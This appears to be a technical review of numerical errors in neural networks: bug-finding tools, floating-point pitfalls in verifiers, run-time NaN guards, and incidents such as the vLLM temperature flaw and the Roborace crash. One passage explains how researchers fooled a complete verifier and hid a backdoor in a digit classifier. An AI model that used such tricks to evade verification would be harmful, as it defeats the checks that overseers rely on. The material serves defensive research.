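On nine architectures with known bugs, DEBAR found all the bugs and raised no false alarms. On 48 large real-world architectures, it took between 3 and 135 seconds per architecture and gave 529 warnings, of which 299 were correct. The other 230 were false alarms, an average of nearly five per architecture.

DEBAR did worse on the 63 programs that Yan and colleagues collected to test GRIST, their gradient-based search tool. DEBAR gave 12 false alarms and missed 31 of the 79 bugs, and GRIST found 30 of those 31. Li and colleagues found that all of DEBAR's misses were in PyTorch programs, which build their sequence of operations as they run. DEBAR could analyse only programs that fix the sequence in advance. It considers every possible value, so it shouldn't miss any bugs in those programs, and it found all 48.

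### RANUM: from a warning to a failing test

Li and colleagues' tool, RANUM, extends DEBAR's analysis to PyTorch programs. An imprecise range can leave the analysis unable to determine how often a loop runs or which part of an array the program selects. So RANUM traces back from each such operation to everything that feeds into it and stores a separate range for every number along the way. Elsewhere it uses shared ranges. It detected all 79 defects, taking at most 3 seconds per case.

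RANUM then tries to confirm each warning with an actual failure. GRIST can also do this, but it is free to choose weights that training might never produce. RANUM looks for a training example that leads to the bad weights. For the two-class classifier, the process is as follows:

1. **Find weights and an input that fail.** RANUM tries 100 random combinations. If none fails, it follows the gradient from the most promising one. Here it finds weights of 5 and −5, biases of 0.9 and −0.9, and the input (10, −10). The logits are 100.9 and −100.9, so both logarithms receive a zero.
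2. **Calculate the gradient that training would need.** One training step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from each weight. If a weight starts at −0.1 and the learning rate is 1, the gradient has to be −5.1 for the weight to reach 5.
3. **Find a training example with that gradient.** RANUM adapts a technique that attackers can use to reconstruct private training data from gradients. It finds the input (5.635, −5.635), labelled as class 1.
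4. **Train and test.** The untrained network gives class 1 a probability of only 9.5%, an error of 0.905. The gradient has a magnitude of 5.635 × 0.905 = 5.1, so one step produces the weights from step 1. The input (10, −10) then causes the failure.

Li and colleagues ran RANUM ten times on each of the 79 defects, and 733 of the 790 runs (92.78%) produced a failing test. RANUM confirmed 73 defects in every run, two in some runs and four in none. In four of the six defects it missed at least once, operations such as softmax or taking a maximum gave the search little or no gradient to follow. The other two were divisions that fail only when the divisor is extremely close to zero.

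Random sampling without gradients succeeded in 649 runs but took an average of 334 seconds instead of 17. When the researchers didn't require a training example, it succeeded in 760 runs, almost as many as GRIST's 766. Most of these defects are therefore easy to trigger if the weights can take any value within their limits, which makes the benchmark less demanding than it looks.

A failing test from RANUM is also limited evidence, because it shows only that one training step on one specially chosen example can produce dangerous weights. Ordinary training takes many small steps on many examples and may never produce weights close to those.

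### Fixes by clipping

RANUM can also suggest a fix, which is to clip certain values to a safe range. The developer chooses whether to clip the inputs, the weights or the operand of the failing operation. RANUM starts with the full valid range and narrows it by 10% per round, shifting its centre away from values that could cause the failure, until the analysis no longer finds a defect.

| Where RANUM may clip | Defects fixed (of 79) |
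|---|---|
| Weights and inputs | 79 |
| Weights only | 72 |
| Inputs only | 37 |

The company that trains a model can change its weights, but a customer can usually control only the inputs and so could fix fewer than half of these defects. The fixes can also be severe. When RANUM could clip both weights and inputs, it needed 30 rounds on average, which leaves about 5% of the original range. Clipping just before the failing operation is less severe because it changes only values that would have caused a failure.

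Li and colleagues found the original repositories for 53 of the defects and compared RANUM's fixes with the developers' own. They judged that 13 needed no fix, for example because the program always used the same weights or because someone had planted the defect to test a tool. For the other 40, they rated RANUM's fix as better in 30 cases, equivalent in 7 and worse in 3. The 30 include cases where the developers had no fix, so they don't show that RANUM's fixes are usually better than the ones developers write. In two of the three worse cases, the developers had added 10⁻⁶ to the operand of a logarithm, whereas RANUM clipped it. Clipping makes the gradient zero below the limit, so the network can't learn from examples where the operand is that small.

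Rounding can also undermine the guarantee behind a suggested fix. For the two-class classifier, Li and colleagues say that RANUM can suggest limiting the inputs to between −1 and 1, which keeps the logits between −30 and 30. In exact arithmetic, 1 − p is then never less than about 9 × 10⁻²⁷, so its logarithm is safe. In float32, however, p rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the other by about 17, and the program still computes log 0. RANUM's evaluation also tests each fix on 1,000 random samples, which should expose a mistake like this one. The other fix Li and colleagues mention, clipping the operand of each logarithm to at least 10⁻³⁸, does work in float32.

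### Does the proof hold for the program that runs?

Most other neural network verifiers prove robustness, meaning that no small change to an input changes the predicted class. Many assume exact real arithmetic, which never overflows. Such a verifier could prove that the three-layer network gives the right prediction for the input (400, 300), even though the float16 program returns NaN.

Rounding can make a robustness proof false even without an overflow. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that the network was robust around it. They then took the nearby image closest to being misclassified and added tiny random changes, hoping that rounding errors would change its predicted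 class.

They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, or 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard chose images at the limit of what MIPVerify could prove, so these errors would be rare on ordinary images. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. Its estimates are loose enough to absorb small rounding errors. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, they made CROWN give wrong results too.

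A malicious designer can make the discrepancy much larger. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network whose behaviour depends on the order in which numbers are added. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴ gives 0, because adding 1 to such a large number changes nothing, but subtracting first gives 1. The network adds the 1 last, while MIPVerify's solver adds it earlier and so analyses a network that behaves differently. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for every setting they tried, with three different solvers.

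Zombori and colleagues used this trick to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. A bright pixel in the top left corner of the image activates the backdoor. That corner is always black in the standard data set. Weights as large as 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, so they spread this factor over 20 or 50 layers. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect other attacks are possible.

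Jia and Rinard discuss two ways to make proofs reliable:

- **Round outwards.** The verifier rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so that the range always contains the computed value. This works only if the verifier knows how the program does its arithmetic. Switching to bfloat16 or a faster algorithm can invalidate the proof.
- **Restrict the network to coarse steps.** If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, the program can round away any small error, and every implementation gets the same result. Integer networks work this way, as long as their sums don't overflow.

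More recent work such as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* includes rounding in the proof from the start.

Another approach is to verify the program's code, using tools that already model floating-point arithmetic exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading C verifiers on 912 small neural network programs with known correct answers. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. The verifiers couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

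A verifier has to catch rounding errors like the one in a test program that computes the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1). The function should never fall as x rises, but in float32 it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the second input takes it past 16, where float32 numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The denominator therefore rounds up, which lowers the result.

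Manino and colleagues found the correct answers for single-variable functions like this one by trying every possible float32 input, about 4.3 billion in all. They also tried every input between −2 and 3 for small networks with a single input. Such a test is as good as a proof for the program and hardware that ran it. Float16 has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a developer can check any function of one float16 number almost instantly. Two float16 inputs have 4.3 billion combinations, and an image has far too many to try.

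### Language models as code checkers

A developer who lacks a suitable verifier for a program could ask a language model to look for errors. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification*, from June 2026, tested 17 models released between October 2023 and February 2026. Each model received a short C function with specific input values and had to name any numerical errors that would occur. The benchmark had 90 functions and 1,130 sets of inputs. The best recent models had overall F1 scores above 0.90.

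Defining each type of error in the prompt and asking for an explanation raised Qwen 3 32B's score from 0.67 to 0.89 and Gemma 3 27B's from 0.35 to 0.63.

The benchmark took its reference answers from the debugging tool FPChecker, which was sometimes wrong. The answers of gpt-oss-120b, one of the best models, differed from FPChecker's on 86 sets of inputs. The researchers examined these by hand and found that the model was right in 28. For example, FPChecker had missed invalid logarithms and square roots because it didn't monitor the mathematical library. The researchers then changed the test programs so that FPChecker could detect these errors.

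Three Gemini models also looked for a NaN planted in a physics simulation of about 60,000 tokens. All three found it when the code divided a − a by a − a. In the hardest version, the numerator and denominator were each sums of computed variables that canceled to zero. The two newer models still found the NaN, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported an ordinary division by zero because it failed to identify that the numerator was also zero.

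These results are useful for finding bugs, but they don't show that a network has none, because the models classified particular inputs and a proof has to cover every possible input. A language model's report of no error is not a guarantee, even if the model is usually right. A language model could still save time by sorting through warnings from a tool like DEBAR, as long as the developer checks the ones it dismisses.

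### Guards at run time

A program can enforce the assumptions behind a proof. If an interval analysis covers weights between −1 and 1 and pixels between 0 and 1, the program can check the weights once when it loads them and each image when it arrives. If either check fails, the program uses a fallback instead of the network.

The simplest guard for operations that no proof covers is to check that their results are finite. Checking only the final output takes little compute, but it misses infinities that a normalisation has already turned into zeros. Checking just before each normalisation detects these infinities.

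A stricter guard compares activations with their normal range. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) used such limits in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* to detect bit flips, which occur when radiation or electrical interference changes a bit in memory. Flipping the top exponent bit of a float32 number turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, 1 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN.

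Geissler and colleagues recorded the highest and lowest activations in each part of three image classifiers, using 143,000 training images. In ResNet-50, the highest values ranged from about 1 to 45, depending on the layer. They then flipped random bits in the weights. About 1.8% of the flips turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, and nearly all of those flips were in the top exponent bit. The prediction was wrong 98% of the time when an activation left its recorded range, and about once in 20,000 times when all activations stayed within range.

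Range limits should also catch many overflows before they happen, because an activation has to leave its normal range before it reaches 65,504. They are less suitable for rounding errors, which can change a result without producing large values. They also raise false alarms on harmless but unusual inputs. Even if new images resemble the training images, about 7 in a million should exceed each layer's recorded maximum. With 50 monitored layers, there could be up to 350 false alarms per million images.

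Whether a range check catches NaNs depends on how it is written. One method that Geissler and colleagues tested replaces values above an upper limit with that limit, replaces values below a lower limit with the lower limit, and keeps all others. A program that applies only this rule keeps NaNs, so it needs a separate check for them, which Geissler and colleagues include.

A program that detects a failure needs a fallback. Geissler and colleagues suggest running the network again, switching to another classifier or, in a vehicle, making an emergency stop. Running the network again helps if a bit flipped in a temporary value. If the bit flipped in a stored weight, the program has to reload the weights first. If the cause is a numerical defect, the network will probably fail again on the same input, so the second run should use a larger number format or a different model.

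Many programs instead replace NaN with zero and continue, which hides the error without fixing it. Suppose a vehicle's classifier has two logits, 3 for "background" and NaN for "pedestrian". If the NaN is kept, both probabilities are NaN, and a simple check can trigger the fallback. If the program replaces the NaN with zero, softmax gives a 95% probability of background, and the output doesn't show that the network failed to compute a score for the pedestrian.

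Geissler and colleagues treat NaNs as detected errors. These may interrupt a system but needn't make it unsafe, because the system can respond to them. Replacing a NaN with zero turns it into a silent error, which they consider more dangerous. Zero is a reasonable replacement only when it is the correct result and the programmer knows why the NaN occurred, as for a fully masked row in attention. Even then, the program should count the replacements, because a sudden increase may mean that the NaNs have another source.

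## What harm can these failures do in deployed systems?

Odena and Goodfellow argue that numerical errors, especially NaNs, could make important systems behave dangerously if nobody finds them until the systems are in use, so developers should look for them before deployment. They mention neural networks for medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, court decisions, air traffic control and power grids, but they don't support the argument with an accident from any of these fields.

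TensorFuzz's experiments support the claim that a rare input can trigger a NaN in a trained network. The NaN causes harm only if the surrounding software passes it on and a machine or person acts on the result.

### How a NaN gets past a safety check

A program that controls a machine usually limits each command before sending it. Suppose a car accepts steering commands from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). A programmer could enforce these limits in several ways, all of which work for ordinary numbers.

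| Limit check | Result if x is NaN |
|---|---|
| If x > 1, use 1; if x < −1, use −1; otherwise keep x | NaN |
| fmax(fmin(x, 1), −1) in C | 1 (full right) |
| fmin(fmax(x, −1), 1) in C | −1 (full left) |
| If −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, use x; otherwise report a fault | fault |

The first check keeps the NaN because both comparisons are false. In C, fmin and fmax ignore a NaN and return the other number, so the next two checks convert a NaN into a hard turn. The direction of the turn depends on which function runs first. Only the last check treats the NaN as a fault.

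A NaN can become an ordinary integer when a program sends it to another device. Many devices exchange data as integers, which can't represent NaN, and C doesn't define the result of converting a NaN to an integer. For a 32-bit integer, Intel processors normally return −2,147,483,648 and ARM processors return 0. If the receiving device instead reads the NaN's bits as an integer, a common float32 NaN becomes 2,143,289,344.

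The surrounding software can also make a NaN last longer. Many networks process each input separately, but the programs that use their results often keep a running value. For example, a program might smooth a network's distance estimates like this:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest estimate

When a program smooths a network's distance estimates by updating a running average, one NaN estimate makes the average NaN, and it stays NaN however good the later estimates are. The program then has no distance estimate until someone restarts it. At 30 images a second, a network that fails on one image in a million fails about once every nine hours. Without smoothing, each failure would lose only a thirtieth of a second of data.

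### A NaN temperature in vLLM

In June 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed a vulnerability in how the language-model server handled temperature, a user setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The server divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of NaN makes every logit NaN.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3405* (2026) explains how vLLM accepted a NaN temperature. vLLM validated the temperature with two comparisons. One tested whether it lay between 0 and a fixed constant, and the other rejected it if it was below 0. Both comparisons are false for NaN, so vLLM accepted it. Positive infinity also passed, because it isn't below 0 and neither comparison rejected large values.

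Both values then reached the GPU code that chooses tokens, where they could crash the process running the model. One user's request could therefore disrupt the service for all other current users. The recommended fix is a single check that the temperature is finite, which returns an error message to the user who sent it if it is not.

The vulnerability's official record, CVE-2026-54235, rates its severity 6.9 out of 10. According to CVE's *vLLM* (2026), an attacker needs no special privileges and can automate the attack, which harms the service's availability but doesn't expose or alter any data. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

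The NaN came from a user's request, not from the model's own arithmetic. The case is still relevant because vLLM is widely used and has many expert contributors, and its checks had the same flaw as the first steering check above.

### The Roborace crash

On October 29, 2020, a driverless race car left the start line at the Thruxton circuit, turned right and hit a concrete barrier. The car was competing in Roborace, a series for autonomous cars, for a team from the Schaffhausen Institute of Technology. Car Throttle's *Roborace Autonomous Car Crashes Into Wall Immediately After Setting Off* put the prototype's value at £800,000.

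One of the team's engineers explained the crash on Reddit, and several news sites reported the explanation. The failure began before the car was driving itself:

1. A human driver took the car to the start line. According to Engadget's *Roborace engineer explains why a driverless racecar drove into a wall*, the engineer suspected a brief spike in the controller's inputs during this lap. The steering command became NaN.
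2. A module that should have kept values within limits let the NaN through, as Hackaday's *Fail Of The Week* (2020) describes.
3. The car's data network had no rule for handling NaN, and it turned the value into a very large number.
4. The steering locked at full right.
5. The car received permission to drive and accelerated normally. Its planned path was correct and the controller tried to steer left, but the steering didn't respond.

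The NaN appeared on the team's screens as one of about 1,500 values, according to the engineer quoted in *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020). The operators normally looked only at the warning indicators, which were all green because the team had written checks only for failures it considered more common.

The controller seems to have been sending ordinary numbers again by the time of the crash, since the logs contain commands to steer left. Checking the latest command at the start line would probably have revealed nothing wrong. The team needed a warning that stayed on after the first NaN, like the processor's invalid-operation flag, or a test that the wheels were turning as commanded.

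The news reports agree, but they all rely on the same engineer, so they don't independently confirm the account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 381* lists the crash as harm caused by an AI system. However, the engineer blamed a controller written in MATLAB, a programming environment for engineers, and none of the reports says that a neural network produced the NaN. The crash is therefore evidence about control software rather than neural networks, but it shows that a NaN can get past a limit check and leave a real car unable to steer. A NaN from a neural network could do the same if it entered similar software.

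### The missed tumours

In the TumorScope case, a real neural network gave wrong answers that contained no NaN. Sharmin and colleagues found that the model missed the tumour in several brain scans. Its scores for four of these scans were between 0.4984 and 0.4991, just below the 0.5 threshold between "no tumor" and "tumor". After a repair, the scores for the same scans were between 0.75 and 0.97.

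Sharmin and colleagues trace the mistake through the network as follows:

1. The first layer, a convolution, looks for small patterns in the image. It returned negative or very small values.
2. ReLU replaced the negative values with zero.
3. The next layer keeps the largest value in each small area. Most areas contained only zeros, so it passed on mostly zeros.
4. The final layers therefore received almost no information about the image.

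The scores fit this explanation. The network ends in a sigmoid function, which turns a logit of zero into a score of exactly 0.5. Scores from 0.4984 to 0.4991 correspond to logits between about −0.006 and −0.004, so the output for every image was almost evenly split between the two classes. A program that reported scores near 0.5 as "uncertain" would have revealed the problem.

It is less clear that this was a numerical error. The repair changed how the program chose the network's initial weights. For a first layer like TumorScope's, with 16 filters that each cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, the new method makes the initial weights about 2.5 times as large on average. Both sizes are far from the limits of float32. The change also required retraining the network, so the "before" and "after" scores come from two networks with different weights.

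A well-known training problem could explain all of this. If a ReLU returns zero for nearly every input, its gradient is also zero, so training can't correct the weights that feed it. This can happen even in exact arithmetic. Sharmin and colleagues list the symptom as a "vanishing gradient". Someone could check whether rounding played a part by running the original trained weights in 64-bit arithmetic and seeing whether the answers change, but the case study doesn't describe such a test.

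The inputs seem to have been unaltered brain scans. Sharmin and colleagues' fuzzer normally alters inputs to cause an error, but the case study describes the images as coming from a public data set and mentions no changes to them. This makes the mistake more realistic but also easier to find. A developer could have found it by measuring the model's accuracy on scans with tumours, and three general-purpose fuzzers in the same study also found the bug. The case is therefore a poor example of a rare failure that validation misses.

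There is also no sign that the mistake affected a patient. Sharmin and colleagues chose TumorScope from GitHub projects with at least 10 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, and they don't say that any hospital used it.

### Forcing a NaN in a speed planner

An attacker may look for failures that ordinary users almost never encounter. *Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) studied networks whose last layer solves an optimisation problem. The earlier layers compute a matrix A and a vector b from the input, and the last layer finds the best decision x that satisfies Ax = b.

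The weak point is the matrix. Suppose the network produces these two equations:

x + y = 2

x + cy = 3

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives y = 1/(c − 1), so y is 1 when c is 2 and 1,000 when c is 1.001. If c is 1, the equations contradict each other and the matrix has no inverse. A solver that doesn't check for this can return NaN.

Engineers measure this danger with the condition number, the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix stretches any vector. It is infinite if the matrix has no inverse. Wong and colleagues used gradients to search for inputs that bring the matrix closer to having no inverse.

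One of their tests used a simulated speed planner for a self-driving car. The network received a picture of a traffic sign, the car's speed, the distance to its destination and the distance to the vehicle ahead. It turned the sign into equations, such as a target speed of zero for a stop sign, and the last layer computed the acceleration and target speed. The attacker could change only the picture.

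| Test | Success rate of the best attack |
|---|---|
| Assigning items to groups, non-square matrix | 100% |
| Assigning items to groups, square matrix | 98% |
| Sudoku puzzles read from images | 100% |
| Speed planning | 100% |

For speed planning, the researchers attacked 30 test images. The other two methods they tried never worked on the planner. The attacker also needed complete access to the network's weights. The study didn't involve a real car, and it doesn't show that a sign on an actual road, seen through a camera from changing angles, would have the same effect.

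The planner had problems even without an attacker. Its average loss on ordinary test data was 7,929 over 30 training runs, with a standard deviation of 38,565, so a few runs must have gone extremely badly. With the researchers' defence at its strictest setting, the average fell to 6.6.

The defence limits the condition number. It calculates how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions (its singular values) and raises any value that is too small. For example, if the values are 100, 10 and 0.001, the condition number is 100 / 0.001 = 100,000. With a limit of 100, the defence raises the smallest value to 1. None of the three attacks produced a NaN at any of the four limits tested, from 2 to 200.

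But the solver then solves a slightly different problem from the one the network produced. Wong and colleagues prove that the relative error in the answer is at most the original condition number divided by the limit. In the example, that is 100,000/100, so the guarantee allows an error 1,000 times as large as the answer. The defence can therefore replace a NaN with a plausible but badly wrong speed. The researchers suggest passing the error estimate to the rest of the system, so that it can check whether the answer is reliable enough to use.

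Wong and colleagues list bugs in which library functions return ordinary but incorrect numbers for a matrix that has no inverse. A developer therefore can't rely on a NaN to reveal the error.

### Images that increase rounding error

In *Induced Numerical Instability*, Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026) tried to cause silent errors in models that answer questions about images. Larger numbers have larger rounding errors, so they searched for small changes to an image that would make the values inside the model as large as possible. Each pixel could change by at most 16 levels out of 255. Like the attack on the speed planner, this attack requires access to the model's weights.

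They tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two captioning and three question-answering benchmarks. They also added random noise of the same maximum size to check that the damage didn't come from noise alone. The table shows some of the results. Caption scores measure how closely the wording matches human-written captions and can exceed 1.

| Model and benchmark | Original images | Random noise | Altered images |
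|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B, MSCOCO captions | 0.664 | 0.649 | 0.273 |
| Idefics3-8B, TextVQA questions | 0.593 | 0.569 | 0.327 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, MSCOCO captions | 1.14 | 1.13 | 0.845 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, VQAv2 questions | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.746 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, VQAv2 questions | 0.701 | 0.666 | 0.689 |

The altered images did much more damage than random noise in many of the tests. LLaVA described one picture as a woman holding a dog in a field, but after the change it described her as "holding a gun and a goat". Wong and colleagues report an average performance drop of about 13%, but Idefics3-8B accounts for more than half of the total drop, and LLaVA lost almost nothing on two of its five benchmarks. On VQAv2, random noise hurt SmolVLM2 more than the altered images did.

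These results don't show that rounding caused the wrong answers. Making the values inside a network larger also changes what they represent, and neural networks can make mistakes after small, carefully chosen changes to an image. If rounding were the main cause, the model's accuracy should recover in float32, whose rounding errors are about 8,000 times smaller than float16's. Wong and colleagues tested this on LLaVA with 200 samples, using altered images designed for the float16 version.

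| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, original images | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Captions, altered images | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.906 |
| Questions, original images | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Questions, altered images | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.727 |

Float32 didn't help on captions. It recovered about 30% of the loss on questions, but that difference is small for a test of this size. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from ordinary sensitivity to the input.

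Wong and colleagues partly accept this. Their definition of instability includes cases where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, which extra precision can't fix. They argue that their method still differs from a standard adversarial attack because it doesn't aim at a wrong answer, and they show that it affects the model's internal activations differently. But their score tables compare it only with random noise and unaltered images, so the tables don't show whether it does more or less damage than a standard attack.

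The total difference between float16 and float32 calculations in Idefics3-8B also grew as the search continued. This shows that the method increases rounding error, but the error could grow without changing many answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues searched for prompts on which bfloat16 and float16 versions of a model disagree. Their search is better evidence about rounding because both versions receive the same prompt.

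### Is a NaN one of the safer failures?

A sceptic could reply to Odena and Goodfellow that a NaN is one of the least dangerous things a network can return. A program can detect a NaN with one comparison but usually can't detect a wrong answer that looks ordinary. Wrong answers are also far more common. The digit classifier in the TensorFuzz experiment misread about 2% of its validation images, so any system that relied on it would already have to tolerate mistakes, and a NaN on one input in a million would hardly add to them.

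NaNs are easy to detect, and Geissler and colleagues, who studied run-time guards, count them as detected errors for that reason. But this only protects a system that checks for NaNs and has a way to respond. vLLM did not check its temperature setting for NaNs, and the Roborace team's screens displayed the NaN without raising an alarm.

In *Beyond NaN*, Wong and colleagues point out that the rest of a system can still process a wrong label, because a label is the kind of value it expects. If a classifier mistakes a 3 for an 8, for example, the next program still receives a valid digit. But a NaN can put the same software into a state that nobody designed or tested, and the wheels of a vehicle may lock if its steering command is NaN.

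A fallback is harder to provide in some systems than in others. A hospital program can send the scan to a doctor, and a chatbot can return an error message. The Roborace car could have stayed at the start line. On a motorway, though, the safest action depends on many circumstances, including the speed of the car in front and whether the vehicle needs to change lanes. Wong and colleagues conclude that no fixed rule can provide a safe default there.

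A car could still fall back on a second, simpler planner that uses the same sensors but doesn't contain the faulty layer. This planner would have to be running already, because one that takes several seconds to start is little use at high speed. It adds cost, and the manufacturer has to test it too.

Even if a failure affects only one random input in a million, an attacker who knows a triggering input can send it a thousand times. A check that catches every failure would still leave the system running on its fallback or refusing requests for as long as the attack lasts.

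### What a car-safety standard asks for

Manufacturers often train a model in one number format and convert it to another for the car's computer. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is a specification for AI in cars that extends two older safety standards. According to ISO's summary, it covers risks from systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. A numerical defect seems to be a systematic error, and a flipped bit a random hardware error.

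The specification gives principles for building an assurance argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough. It doesn't set detailed technical requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, which its introduction says isn't possible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. One chapter covers confidence in the frameworks and tools used to develop the model, which matters because a library or compiler can introduce numerical errors of its own.

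The ISO draft of August 2024 also lists a section on the "target execution environment", the hardware and software that will run the model. Its topics include demonstrating safety in that environment, optimising the model's parameters and analysing differences. The section is in an informative annex, which in ISO documents gives guidance but sets no requirements.

The manufacturer therefore has to decide what evidence would justify converting a model. Comparing the original and converted models on the same images would have exposed the fault in Nishikawa's float16 engine, which returned identical logits for almost every image. The same comparison would probably miss an overflow that affects one image in a million. To guard against such a rare overflow, the manufacturer would need other evidence, such as an interval analysis of the converted model or a tested fallback for non-finite values.

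Rules for ordinary software can be more specific. A commenter on Hackaday's article pointed to FLP04-C, a guideline in the CERT C coding standard under which programmers should check floating-point inputs for exceptional values such as NaN. That check would have stopped the Roborace steering command before it reached the car's data network.
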